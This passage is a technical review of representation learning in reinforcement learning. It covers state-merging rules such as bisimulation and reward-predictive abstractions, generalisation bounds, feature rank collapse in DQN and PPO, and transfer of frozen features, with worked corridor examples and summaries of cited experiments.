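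## Merging states and choosing which differences to keep

State abstraction lets the designer choose which differences between states to keep, whereas a bit penalty only limits how much information an encoder keeps. The designer picks a rule for when two states count as one, and the agent learns a single value or action for each group. This speeds up learning because experience in one state applies to the whole group. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, is an early general treatment of carrying such groups from one task to another. The groups help only if their states are still interchangeable in the new task, which depends on the merging rule.

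### Rules for merging states

The common rules use the language of Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard formal description of a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Bisimulation is the strictest of them. It merges two states s and t only if, for every action a and every group C of merged states,

r(s, a) = r(t, a) and P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, a)

where r is the expected reward and P(C | s, a) is the probability of landing in C. An agent that knows only its group can then predict later groups and rewards as well as an agent that knows its exact state.

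An MDP homomorphism also merges states that match only after their actions are renamed. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) illustrates this with a two-by-two grid whose goal is in the top right corner. The agent should move right from the top left cell and up from the bottom right cell. Bisimulation keeps these cells apart because the same action has different results in them. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal maps one cell onto the other if "up" is swapped with "right" and "down" with "left". A homomorphism therefore merges the two cells, which leaves three states.

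The remaining rules merge states that have equal action values, equal state values or the same best action, regardless of where the actions lead.

A corridor of five cells shows how much each rule merges. The goal is in the middle and the discount is 0.9. Unlike in the earlier corridors, the agent collects its reward of 1 by acting in the goal cell, so that cell also has a value. From left to right, the values are 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.81.

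| Rule | Two states merge if | Groups in the corridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bisimulation | Every action has the same reward and leads to the same groups | 5 |
| Equal action values | The best return after each action is the same | 5 |
| MDP homomorphism | They satisfy bisimulation after renaming the actions | 3 |
| Equal values | The best return is the same | 3 |
| Equal best action | The same action is optimal | 2 |

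Both actions are equally good in the goal cell, so under the last rule it can join either group.

Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call one abstraction finer than another if the second merges every pair of states that the first merges. Bisimulation is finer than all the other rules. Merging states with equal action values is finer than merging those with equal values or those with equal best actions, and merging by homomorphism is finer than merging states with equal values. In every other pair of rules, neither is finer. For example, equal values and equal best actions have no order because the two ends of the corridor have the same value but different best actions, while the two leftmost cells have the same best action but different values.

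### Moving the goal in the corridor

An encoder that keeps only the value merges the two ends of the corridor, and also the two cells next to the goal. If the goal moves to the left end, the values from left to right become 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656. A new head still receives the same features for both ends. If the agent visits the two ends equally often, the head will learn the average of 1 and 0.656, which is 0.828, and be wrong by 0.172 at each end.

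The diversity score would not catch this, because it treats states with equal values as diverse.

The homomorphism merges the same cells as the value does, so it fails in the same way. The corridor is symmetric only while the goal is in the middle. Bisimulation keeps all five cells, so it supports any goal position but doesn't compress anything.

Whether a merge does harm depends on the new task and on what the head outputs. An encoder that keeps only the best action for the original task can still support a good policy when the goal moves to the left end, because the best action is then "left" in every cell. If the goal moves to the second cell from the left, the best action is "right" in the first cell and "left" in the third, and the encoder may have merged those two cells.

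On the source task, an action-value head keeps a DQN encoder from merging some states. The head has to favor "right" at one end of the corridor and "left" at the other, so the encoder can place the two ends close together but can't merge them completely. It can still merge cells that agree on every action value, like (5, 7) and (6, 6) in the large maze.

### What happens inside a merged state

Merging can also make the result of an action depend on what the agent did earlier. In an example from Vereecken and colleagues, action a leads from state 1 to state 2a, and action b leads from state 1 to state 2b. Action a then leads from 2a to state 3 with no reward, but from 2b to state 4 with a reward of 1. Once 2a and 2b are merged, we can't say what action a does there without knowing the previous action.

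The usual remedy is to average over the states in a group, using weights that the designer chooses. With equal weights, action a in the merged state earns 0.5 and leads to state 3 half the time. A head trained on merged features also learns an average, but it is weighted by how often the agent visits each state. If the agent arrives through action b nine times out of ten, the head learns to predict a reward of 0.9. An agent that later starts elsewhere or follows a different policy will visit the two states in different proportions, so the old average will be wrong even though the environment hasn't changed.

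### Representations that predict rewards

Lehnert and colleagues distinguish two criteria for an abstraction. A reward-maximising abstraction lets the agent find a good policy on the current task. A reward-predictive abstraction lets it predict the rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. If φ(s) is the group that contains state s, the second criterion requires

E[(R₁, …, R_t) | s, a₁, …, a_t] = E[(R₁, …, R_t) | φ(s), a₁, …, a_t]

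for every state and every action sequence a₁, …, a_t. In their three-by-three grid, the sequence "right, up, right" from the left column earns 0, 0 and 1 in every row, so merging each column into one state satisfies the condition. Merging all nine cells does not, because the column determines whether a move to the right earns a reward.

Merging states by value can fail on new tasks because a value is a discounted sum of future rewards, and different reward sequences can have the same sum. With a discount of 0.9, a state that gives a reward of 0.9 now and a state that gives a reward of 1 one step later both have a value of 0.9. If a new task changes only one of these rewards, the merged states no longer have the same value.

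When two states earn the same rewards after every possible action sequence, the match usually reflects something lasting about the environment rather than coincidence, such as a row that never matters or a colour that has no effect. Groups of such states record only which states are equivalent, not where actions lead or what rewards they earn, so the agent can relearn both over the same groups on a new task. In representation transfer, the groups correspond to the frozen encoder and the relearned part to the new head.

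In the five-cell corridor, an agent that starts at the left end and moves right three times earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1. An agent that starts at the right end and makes the same moves earns nothing, because it keeps bumping into the wall. A reward-predictive abstraction therefore does not merge the two ends, and the same kind of comparison separates all five cells.

Different states can still have the same expected rewards by coincidence. *Encoding Reusable Knowledge in State Representations*, a doctoral thesis (Lehnert, 2021), constructs a case in which no two states are bisimilar but real-valued features predict expected rewards perfectly. For instance, one state may lead to a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and another to a coin flip between rewards of 1 and 0. The expected rewards match, so the condition permits merging the states. If a new task raises the guaranteed reward to 0.8, the merge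 is wrong.

### Testing every way to merge nine states

Lehnert and colleagues compared the two criteria without relying on a learning algorithm. They listed all 21,147 possible abstractions of tasks with nine states and scored each one on a randomly chosen task, either by the reward its policy earned or by its error in predicting reward sequences. They then tested the best 5% under each criterion on the other tasks in the same set.

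They ran this test on three sets of tasks:

- Column worlds, where the rewarded column and a barrier change between tasks.
- A hundred random tasks that share one hidden three-state structure but have different transitions and rewards.
- Grid worlds with changing goals and walls, which no abstraction can compress without some loss.

In all three sets, the abstractions with low prediction error earned more on the new tasks. In the grid worlds, the advantage shrank when Lehnert and colleagues allowed only abstractions with three states. Some abstractions with six or seven states were still close to optimal. When the goal can be anywhere, the agent needs to know its own position, whatever criterion is used to choose the abstraction.

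A second experiment used a sequence of 20 tasks, each built from one of two hidden abstractions. The agent could store and reuse abstractions. With the reward-predictive criterion, it stored exactly two and recognised which one fitted each task. With the reward-maximising criterion, it needed at least four or five to reach the same reward, and under some settings it stored a new one for nearly every task.

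These agents knew each task's transitions and rewards completely. In a third experiment, the agent had to learn by trial and error in mazes of 10 by 10 cells, where an irrelevant variable doubled the number of states to 200. In some tasks, every cell was randomly light or dark. In others, the cells in the right half were randomly red, green or blue. Some later tasks used a mirror image of an earlier maze, which changed the best action in every cell.

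The reward-predictive agent learned one abstraction for light and dark on the first task and one for the colours on the second. It reused them on the next three tasks and learned those faster, even when the maze was different. The other agent merged states with approximately equal action values and reused an abstraction only on the third task, which was identical to the first. Its groups of states contained the solution to one maze, as the features of an encoder specialised to one goal would.

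In these mazes, transferring successor features made learning slower than starting from scratch. Successor features count future visits to features under one policy, so they depend on the agent's route, which had changed. In another task, the agent played a musical scale on a guitar, where several fretboard positions produce the same note. Merging positions by note helped with a second scale even though its notes were in a different order, but reusing successor features did not give the same benefit.

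Nearly all these tasks were small and shared a hidden abstraction with the next task. Lehnert and colleagues did not study how an agent learns after merging states that should stay separate. Lehnert's thesis extends the method to images by training networks to predict rewards and successor features, then clustering states whose predictions agree. It reports that the resulting model sped up learning on new tasks in a visual control problem. This version is the closest to a deep encoder, but it still depends on the same states being equivalent in later tasks.

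### A bound for tasks unlike the training task

An agent that merges no states keeps every difference that might matter in a later task. But it has to learn about each state separately, and in a later task it may reach states it has never seen. *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the trade-off within a single task. An agent with little data may do better with a coarse abstraction because there is less to learn, but with a lot of data it should prefer a fine one that is faithful to the task.

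Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, extend this trade-off to tests that differ from training. Their agent receives only observations, not the state itself, so it has to act on its history of observations and actions. The abstraction sorts the infinitely many possible histories into a finite number of groups. Training and test use the same environment but start in different places, and a test that starts farther from the goal can require much longer sequences of actions than any in training.

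Their bound on the reward the agent loses in the test is

loss ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · Σ [ e_r + (γ/2) · V_max · e_p + o_r + (γ/2) · V_max · o_p ]

V_max is the largest possible value. The approximation errors e_r and e_p measure how far the rewards and transitions of the merged test task are from the real ones. The out-of-distribution errors o_r and o_p measure how far the merged training task is from the merged test task. Each term is an average over the states the agent would visit in the test, and the sum has one part for visits under the best policy and one for visits under the agent's own.

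If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.9, V_max is 10. With no reward errors and both transition errors at 0.01, the bound on the loss is 1.8, out of a possible 10. Once both transition errors exceed about 0.056, the bound exceeds 10, so it is uninformative. Transition errors can be as large as 2, so the bound is more useful for identifying where losses come from than for predicting their size.

Averaging error over visits allows much more merging than bisimulation does. Suppose the agent starts N cells from a goal and always walks left towards it. An abstraction with one state for the goal and one for everywhere else predicts badly only in the last cell before the goal, which is a small part of a long walk. A worst-case rule would not allow this merge. But the average also depends on the policy, as Mustakim and Lehnert point out. If the agent always walks right, it never sees a reward, and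 merging the whole corridor into one state produces no error.

They list four sources of error:

| Error | What goes wrong | Effect of using fewer abstract states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | The abstraction merges histories that need different actions | Usually larger |
| Type 2 | The agent has too little training data for each abstract state | Smaller |
| Type 3 | The test leads to abstract states that training rarely or never reached | Often smaller |
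| Type 4 | The same abstract state behaves differently in training and test | Depends on the tasks |

One cause of Type 4 errors is that a merged state averages over the states it combines. In the example with states 2a and 2b, merging is harmless only while the agent keeps arriving through a and b in the same proportions.

The theory covers zero-shot generalisation, where the agent acts in the test without further training. In representation transfer, a new head can relearn what each abstract state does, which would correct many Type 4 errors, and the agent can visit states that the original training missed. Mustakim and Lehnert likewise suggest that reusing only the abstraction would reduce Type 4 errors. A new head can't correct Type 1 errors, because the abstraction has removed the distinctions it needs. Their theory also keeps the goal fixed, so it doesn't cover the moved goal in the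 corridor.

### The U shape and what it assumes

Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that the loss bound has a U shape. It is high with very few abstract states, falls as their number n grows, and then rises again. With A actions and T training steps, it is of the order of

1/n^A + (1 − u) · ε + u + B, where u = (n − 1) / (T + n − 1)

Here ε is the agent's error on abstract states it has visited, and B covers Type 4 errors. The quantity u is the expected share of test time the agent spends in abstract states it never visited in training. With 1,000 training steps, u is about 1% for 10 abstract states, 9% for 100 and 50% for 1,000.

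The rising side of the U depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent knows every abstract state it has visited to within ε, even after a single visit. In practice ε should grow with n, because the same data has to cover more states. The second is that the training visits and the test visits are drawn separately, with every possible distribution equally likely, so the training visits don't help predict which states the test will visit. Real tasks can be much easier than this if the test revisits familiar states, or much harder if it needs states that training could never reach.

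The falling side has a weaker basis. In the proof, the reward error shrinks like 1/n^(1/A), but the final formula has 1/n^A, which shrinks far faster. With four actions, 1,000 training steps, and ε and B set to zero, the published formula is lowest at 5 abstract states. With the rate from the proof, it is lowest at nearly 100. Neither number is a recommendation, because both depend on hidden constants.

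The proof's rate for transition errors doesn't shrink as states are added. With four actions, it rises from 0.94 for 10 abstract states to 0.998 for 1,000. Transition error itself need not fall steadily as the number of states grows. If the agent merges everything into one state, the error is zero, because every action leads back to that state. Having too few states does prevent good behaviour. For example, when the goal is in the middle of the five-cell corridor, the two ends need different actions, so an agent that merges them can't act optimally in both. But the formula doesn't establish how quickly this problem goes away as states are added.

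An upper bound that rises with n also can't show that the actual loss rises. Mustakim and Lehnert's bound supports the conclusion that a small, finite set of abstract states can help with generalising to more complex tasks, but not their suggestion that such a set is necessary. Their experiments are better evidence that too many states can hurt.

### Finding a goal by warm and cold

In the warm-cold task, an agent on an endless grid has to find a goal it can't see. After each move it observes "warm" if it got closer and "cold" if it got farther away. It never learns its position. It only has to remember enough recent moves to know which of eight directions to head in.

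The abstraction keeps only the last k actions and observations. With four actions and two observations, there are at most 8^k different memories, which is 64 for k = 2 and 4,096 for k = 4. Training episodes start within three steps of the goal, while test episodes start farther away, for example at 10, 50 or 100 steps.

Mustakim and Lehnert listed every memory that could arise from the training starts within a fixed horizon and counted how often each action was the best one, instead of training an agent by trial and error. In the test, the agent picked actions in proportion to those counts, or at random if its current memory was not on the list. This removes Type 2 errors, because there is no shortage of experience.

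The results for starts 50 steps from the goal were:

| Length of memory | Mistakes | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One or two steps | Many | The memory doesn't identify the right direction |
| Four steps | Few | |
| More than four steps | More again | The memory never came up in training |

With long memories, the agent rarely made mistakes when its memory was on the list, and the extra errors came from memories that were missing from it. A long memory nearly determines the agent's position, and positions 50 steps out never occurred in training. With a memory that worked well, the number of mistakes grew roughly in proportion to the distance to the goal.

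This experiment shows a U shape that the formula can't explain. In the formula, u goes to zero as training becomes unlimited, because every abstract state eventually turns up. The missing memories never appeared here, even with exhaustive training, because no training start could lead to them.

The rise is also steeper than it has to be because the agent chooses randomly when it has no matching memory. An agent that looked up the last four steps whenever it couldn't find the last eight would avoid much of the harm. A neural network produces an answer even for an unfamiliar history, and that answer could be better or worse than a random one. The experiment therefore shows how extra detail can hurt, but not how much it would hurt a trained encoder.

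The second example shows how much the choice of source task matters. An agent in a corridor first sees a sign that points left or right to the goal, and then nothing useful. Three abstract states are enough, one for each sign and one for the goal. An agent that uses them and trains at short distances on both sides of the goal also succeeds from farther away, whereas an agent that uses its complete history soon acts at random. But if all the training starts are on one side, the agent sees only one of the signs and can't learn what the other one means, because even the right abstraction doesn't help with a state that the source task never visits.

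### What DQN and PPO merge on their own

No one specifies which states a deep network should merge, so Halvagal and colleagues measured which ones it represents similarly. They trained DQN and PPO on a maze modelled on one used with mice, where the agent makes six left-or-right choices to reach the goal. The two networks had the same architecture except for their heads, and both solved the maze.

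They then recorded the features of every state, subtracted the average and computed the cosine similarity of each pair of states. They compared the average similarity over all pairs with the averages over two kinds of equivalent pairs. Pairs that are equivalent under the task's symmetry, which an MDP homomorphism merges, make up 2.4% of all pairs, and pairs that share the same best action make up 30%.

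DQN merged states that are equivalent under the symmetry, meaning that it gave them features pointing in similar directions. PPO merged states that share a best action. Neither showed much of the other pattern. Only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are symmetric, so PPO's pattern can't be a side effect of symmetry. Of the symmetric pairs, 62% share a best action. The other 38% need different actions, so DQN can't have merged them completely.

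The difference might also have come from the data, since DQN learns from stored experience and PPO from its most recent actions. Halvagal and colleagues tested this with SARSA, which learns values, as DQN does, but from recent actions, as PPO does. On a smaller maze, SARSA's features showed the symmetry, as DQN's did. This is good evidence that the pattern comes from learning values rather than from how the agent collects its data.

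It is less clear that DQN learns the symmetry itself. Halvagal and colleagues note that the value function in this maze has the same structure as the homomorphism. DQN could be placing states with similar values together, which would be specialisation to the source task. A maze where some states have equal values but are not symmetric would distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, DQN and PPO both gave similar features to states that share an action, but only DQN did so for mirrored states. In the video game Pong, DQN's features for mirrored states were only slightly more similar than the baseline, and PPO grouped states by action only in its last layers.

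### Transfer between three Atari games

Halvagal and colleagues expected features that capture symmetry to be more reusable than features organised by action. They trained each agent on one of three Atari games for 10 million steps, gave it a new head and continued training it on another game. The table shows average scores over the last 200 episodes, from three seeds per setting.

| Source and target | DQN from scratch | DQN after source | PPO from scratch | PPO after source |
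| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pong to Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders to Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout to Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders to Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout to Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
| Pong to Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

DQN did better after source training in five of the six pairs, although one of those gains was only 0.02. PPO did better in one. Most of DQN's gains were about the size of the variation between runs or smaller. Its largest change was a loss, when starting from Space Invaders halved its score in Pong. QRDQN, a relative of DQN that predicts the whole distribution of returns, gained in four pairs and lost in two, including Space Invaders to Pong.

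Halvagal and colleagues point out that Space Invaders is symmetric from left to right and Pong from top to bottom. This change of direction can't be the whole explanation, because Breakout is also symmetric from left to right, and DQN gained slightly when transferred from Breakout to Pong.

Training on the source game also has to stop early. Many agents trained on it for the full 200 million steps showed no transfer or negative transfer, though these runs had only one seed each. Halvagal and colleagues suspect that the networks had lost some of their ability to learn. That explanation would apply only if the encoder kept learning on the new game, and they don't describe freezing it, so the experiment is closer to fine-tuning than to representation transfer.

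They call the link between symmetry and transfer a correlation, and they propose training PPO with an extra loss that makes its features respect the symmetry. If PPO then transferred better, the features would be the likely cause. Another test would freeze both encoders and train the same kind of new head on each, in a maze where the goal moves. An experimenter would know which pairs of states the old task had merged, and could check whether the new head fails on exactly those states.

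## When features become too simple

Bit penalties and merging rules simplify features deliberately. Training can also simplify them unintentionally, sometimes so much that the agent can no longer learn. The usual symptom is rank collapse, in which the effective rank falls to a small fraction of the number of features.

A falling rank can be harmless. In the five-cell corridor, a linear head needs only one feature while the goal stays in the middle. To express the value function for each of the five possible goals, it needs features of rank 5. An encoder that drops from rank 5 to rank 1 can therefore still represent the value function for the middle goal, but not for the other goals. The rank can also fall because features are stuck at zero, and then the agent gets worse at reaching the middle goal too.

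### Learning from the network's own predictions

A DQN agent bootstraps, meaning its training targets include its own value estimate for the next state. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that bootstrapping lowers the effective rank of the learned features. They studied both online and offline reinforcement learning, where an offline agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions. In the offline Atari runs, the rank fell after an initial learning period, often to between 20 and 100 for 512 features. Returns generally fell with it, and a dataset four times as large didn't prevent the drop.

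They then changed one part of the training at a time, mostly in a small grid world where they could compute the optimal action values exactly:

| Change to training | Does the rank still collapse? | Explanation it tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start each round of fitting from a new network | Yes | Damage left over from earlier training |
| Estimate the values of one fixed policy | Yes | The policy keeps changing |
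| Fit the exact optimal values | No | Any training of this network lowers the rank |
| Fit the returns the agent actually received | No | Bootstrapping |

The last two rows suggest that bootstrapping causes this effect, and a small calculation shows how it can. Suppose every state leads back to itself, the discount is 0.99, and the rewards across states are the sum of two patterns, each of strength 1. In the true values, each pattern then has strength 100. Suppose also that one round of fitting reproduces 99% of the first pattern in its targets but 91% of the second, which is harder for the network to fit.

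Fitting the true returns once gives the two patterns strengths of 99 and 91, so both are preserved. With bootstrapping, each round builds its targets from the previous round's estimate and loses the same fraction of each pattern again. The strengths settle at about 50 and 9, so the value function loses most of the second pattern even though each round fits its targets well.

Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument about the features, using a linear network. Gradient descent strengthens the dominant directions of the features much faster than the weak ones, so the effective rank falls within each round. Near the end of learning, the new targets are almost the same as the old estimates, so they do little to restore the weak directions. To prove that these losses of rank accumulate over rounds, they replace gradient descent with an objective that penalizes rank directly. The proof therefore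 applies to a simplified model, and the controls are better evidence.

Reusing data more heavily makes the problem worse. DQN normally makes one update for every four steps in an Atari game. With more updates per step, the rank fell sooner and the returns were lower.

To test whether a higher rank helps, Kumar and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

(largest singular value)² − (smallest singular value)²

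With 5% of the recorded Atari data, the penalty improved DQN in all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an offline method that lowers the value estimates for actions missing from the data, in 11 of 16 games, by a median of 14.1%. In online training with heavy data reuse, it raised Rainbow's median performance by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. The paper describes the penalty as treating a symptom. The penalty also depends on the features' scale, so shrinking all the features lowers it without changing their effective rank.

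### Losing the ability to fit new targets

A network can output zero everywhere because its last-layer weights are zero or because all its ReLU units are stuck at zero. The first network can learn a new target easily, but the second can hardly learn at all. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) measure this ability to learn new targets. They train saved copies of a network on a new target function for a fixed amount of training and record the remaining error. If the error is larger for copies saved later in the original training, the network has lost capacity.

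The first experiment used 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Each network learned to copy the outputs of a randomly initialised network, then those of another, through 30 targets in a row. Small networks got worse at fitting later targets. Networks with about a million parameters got better, so training on a sequence of targets doesn't always reduce a network's ability to fit new ones.

They also trained saved DQN, QR-DQN and Rainbow agents to fit random targets on Atari screens, with 50,000 training steps per target. In most games, agents saved later fit the targets modestly worse.

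The collapse was more severe in games with sparse rewards. Lyle and colleagues counted the singular values above a fixed threshold, without dividing by their sum as the effective rank does. This count falls if all features shrink towards zero, while the effective rank may not change. By this measure, the features of several agents collapsed in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent almost never earns a reward, but not in Pong, which gives frequent rewards.

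In games where Rainbow scores below human level, agents with a low rank generally earned less than half the human score. One agent trained on a version of Pong with fewer rewards began to improve only after its rank recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that a high enough rank seems necessary for learning but not sufficient, since an agent can also fail because of poor exploration or an unstable update rule.

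One remedy, InFeR, adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to match 100 times the values they had before training. This improved Rainbow on average across 57 Atari games. The improvement was largest on games where Rainbow was weak, including Montezuma's Revenge, but performance fell on some games.

The gain from InFeR might come from preserving some random features that the head can use, or from keeping the whole network from drifting. Lyle and colleagues attached the features of an untrained network to an ordinary Rainbow agent and it did no better, which rules out the first explanation. They also doubled the width of the last hidden layer in the games where InFeR had hurt performance. This reduced or eliminated the harm, and in some of these games InFeR then improved performance. InFeR therefore seems to use up some of the network's capacity to change, which hurts performance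 in small networks.

Capacity loss mostly concerns fine-tuning. Representation transfer depends much more on whether the frozen features still distinguish the states that an agent must tell apart in the new task.

### An unreliable sign

In *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested whether rank predicts performance well enough to choose between agents. They used Atari, a set of small diagnostic tasks and a 3D navigation task. With one algorithm, a small batch size and a few learning rates, agents with a higher rank did better, as in the earlier work. With more models and a wider range of settings, the relationship disappeared and almost reversed. Some agents with collapsed features performed as well as the best in the narrow comparison, and some with a high rank performed badly.

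The activation function accounted for much of this. Across 256 settings on two Atari games, they compared agents whose rank was above the median with the rest:

| Game | Activation | Gain in normalised score with higher rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | ReLU | 0.089 |
| Asterix | tanh | 0.009 (not significant) |
| Gravitar | ReLU | 1.146 |
| Gravitar | tanh | 0.185 |

Dead ReLU units add nothing to the rank, so a 512-unit layer with 450 dead units has a rank of at most 62. Gulcehre and colleagues found a strong correlation between the number of dead units and the effective rank at the end of training. In ReLU networks, a low rank late in training often means dead units, which can also explain poor returns. Tanh units don't die this way, and in tanh networks the rank is a much weaker guide to returns.

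They also found several ways to raise the rank without improving the agent. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised it by about 67 on average. Adding a strong auxiliary loss that matches each screen with an altered copy of itself prevented collapse but lowered the returns. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, kept a higher rank than DQN but scored lower and was less robust to shifted or rescaled images at test time.

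Unstable training can also cause collapse without bootstrapping. Behaviour cloning doesn't bootstrap, but its rank still collapsed at high learning rates. Kumar and colleagues' controls therefore show only that bootstrapping makes collapse likely at settings where ordinary regression is safe.

The timing of the drop also matters. Gulcehre and colleagues describe three phases in offline DQN agents with ReLU units:

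1. The rank drops within a few updates, sometimes to a single digit, while the agent learns simple behaviour. Few units are dead, and the drop does no visible harm.
2. The rank rises and levels off, and the agent learns behaviour that earns high returns.
3. The rank drops again, often to 1, many units are dead, and the returns usually fall.

Not every agent reaches phase 3, but one with a high learning rate can get there while one with a low learning rate is still in phase 1. Both agents' features have a low rank, although the first agent has had too much training and the second needs more.

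The timing also affects how useful the rank is for choosing an agent. Gulcehre and colleagues used the rank to pick a learning rate without running the agents in the game, and measured the regret, the gap to the best choice. After 2 million updates, choosing the highest rank gave a regret of 0.24, compared with 0.45 for choosing the fewest dead units. After 20 million updates, the regret was 0.40 for the rank and 0.25 for dead units. An experimenter would therefore have to know in advance which criterion works better for a given length of training.

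These results are compatible with Kumar and colleagues' gains, because raising the rank can help an agent only if it has too few usable directions. Their DQN agents with little data may have had too few.

### Collapse in PPO

PPO trains on each batch of experience several times. To guard against sudden changes in the policy, it stops rewarding further change in an action's probability once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a narrow range around 1. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) found that this doesn't prevent collapse.

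In one study of PPO agents on six Atari games and four simulated bodies, with five seeds per setting, the rank of the policy network's features declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of body and activation function. Training for more epochs on each batch sped up the decline. Performance collapsed in three of the games and on three of the bodies. The critic didn't cause the collapse in the game Phoenix, because its feature rank was still high when the policy failed.

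The safeguard fails because it limits each state separately, while an update for one state also changes the policy in states with similar features. Suppose only one feature is alive, with value 1 in state x and 2 in state y, and the policy chooses between two actions with probability 0.5 each. The safeguard allows the ratio of new to old probability to reach 1.2, which is a probability of 0.6. If the same action is good in both states, its probability reaches 0.6 first in y, where updates stop, while updates from x continue. By the time x reaches 0.6, the shared weights have pushed the probability in y to about 0.69, a ratio of 1.38. If the two states had orthogonal features, both would stop at 1.2.

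Moalla and colleagues saw the same pattern in trained agents. Policy changes far beyond the limit occurred alongside very low rank, large inputs to the last hidden layer's activation and many dead units, while agents with richer features showed no such relationship. In Atari, the problem appeared at single-digit ranks. Their measure squares the singular values, which usually gives lower numbers than Kumar and colleagues' measure, so the two thresholds aren't interchangeable. A single low measurement isn't enough to identify a problem, because the early single-digit ranks in Gulcehre and colleagues' offline agents were harmless.

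The collapsed agents acted almost at random, with the same action probabilities in every state, because all the units were dead and the output came from a constant term. An experimenter who tracked only the policy's randomness might mistake this for healthy exploration. The networks had also lost the capacity to fit new targets, so they didn't recover.

To slow this process, Moalla and colleagues added a penalty, called PFO, on how much the inputs to the last hidden layer's activation function change from one policy to the next. PFO raised the rank, reduced dead units and prevented collapse in the two Atari games where they examined it most closely. This supports the idea that the features help cause the collapse, though the penalty changes the whole course of learning and not just the rank.

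In another of their experiments, a lower rank did no harm. When the policy and the critic shared one encoder, the highest ranks fell and the lowest rose towards low but not extreme values in two games with frequent rewards, and the worst runs improved. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, sharing caused complete collapse. Sharing also became harmful in Phoenix when they hid 90% of the rewards at random. A shared encoder can therefore simplify features in a useful or harmful way, depending on how much reward the agent gets to learn from.

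### Sparse training and several tasks

Later work has confirmed that rank and returns often rise together, but with clear exceptions. Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, removed connections from networks that learn several tasks at once. This makes the weights sparse, whereas the maze study had sparse features. Gradual pruning removes the smallest weights bit by bit, while SET keeps the number of connections fixed but continually replaces some of them.

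They tested three designs on sets of three, five and seven grid-world tasks. One shares a single network, one combines several expert networks, and the third, MOORE, also keeps the experts' features orthogonal. The average normalised returns on five tasks, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the runs, were:

| Training | Shared network | Experts | MOORE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All connections kept | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
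| Gradual pruning | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| SET | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Reset inactive units | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.60 |

In the first two designs, the sparse networks had fewer inactive units, a higher or steadier rank, and higher returns. In MOORE, SET also reduced inactive units, but returns fell. MOORE already keeps features apart by design, so it may have had little to gain from SET.

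Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer, left very few units inactive, but the rank was severely low and the returns were the worst in all three designs. Counting only inactive units would have missed this failure, so recording the rank is also useful.

On ten robot manipulation tasks, the success rate was 81% with only the policy network pruned, 75% with both networks pruned, and 73% with neither pruned. The case for pruning is fairly good, but Todorov and colleagues treat the feature measurements as correlates, not causes. Their agents learned all the tasks together, so the results don't show that pruned features transfer to a new task.

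Learning on new tasks can also stall without a loss of capacity. The plateau that Seth and colleagues found at high task diversity remained when they used continual backprop, a method designed to preserve a network's ability to learn, while success on old tasks kept rising. They suspect the agent is biased towards whatever it learned to represent first, but they didn't test this.

### The same problem in image classifiers

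Image classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because their targets don't change and researchers can train many of them. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight networks with each of nine losses, all using the same architecture, on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them for each of eight other datasets.

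They also measured class separation, which is one minus the average distance between images of the same class divided by the average distance between all images. If images of one class are 0.1 apart on average and all images are 0.5 apart, the separation is 0.8. These are the results for five of the losses, with accuracy in per cent:

| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Car models, frozen features | Pet breeds, frozen features | Car models, fine-tuned |
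| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax (the standard loss) | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 91.2 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 91.4 |

The standard loss had the lowest ImageNet accuracy and the most transferable features. Across the nine losses, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93.

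Switching losses changes many things at once, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax loss. Raising it from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at about 77.6% but increased the separation from 0.562 to 0.770. Accuracy at classifying car models fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. As with the merged maze cells, someone tuning on the source task alone would have had no reason to prefer the features that transferred better.

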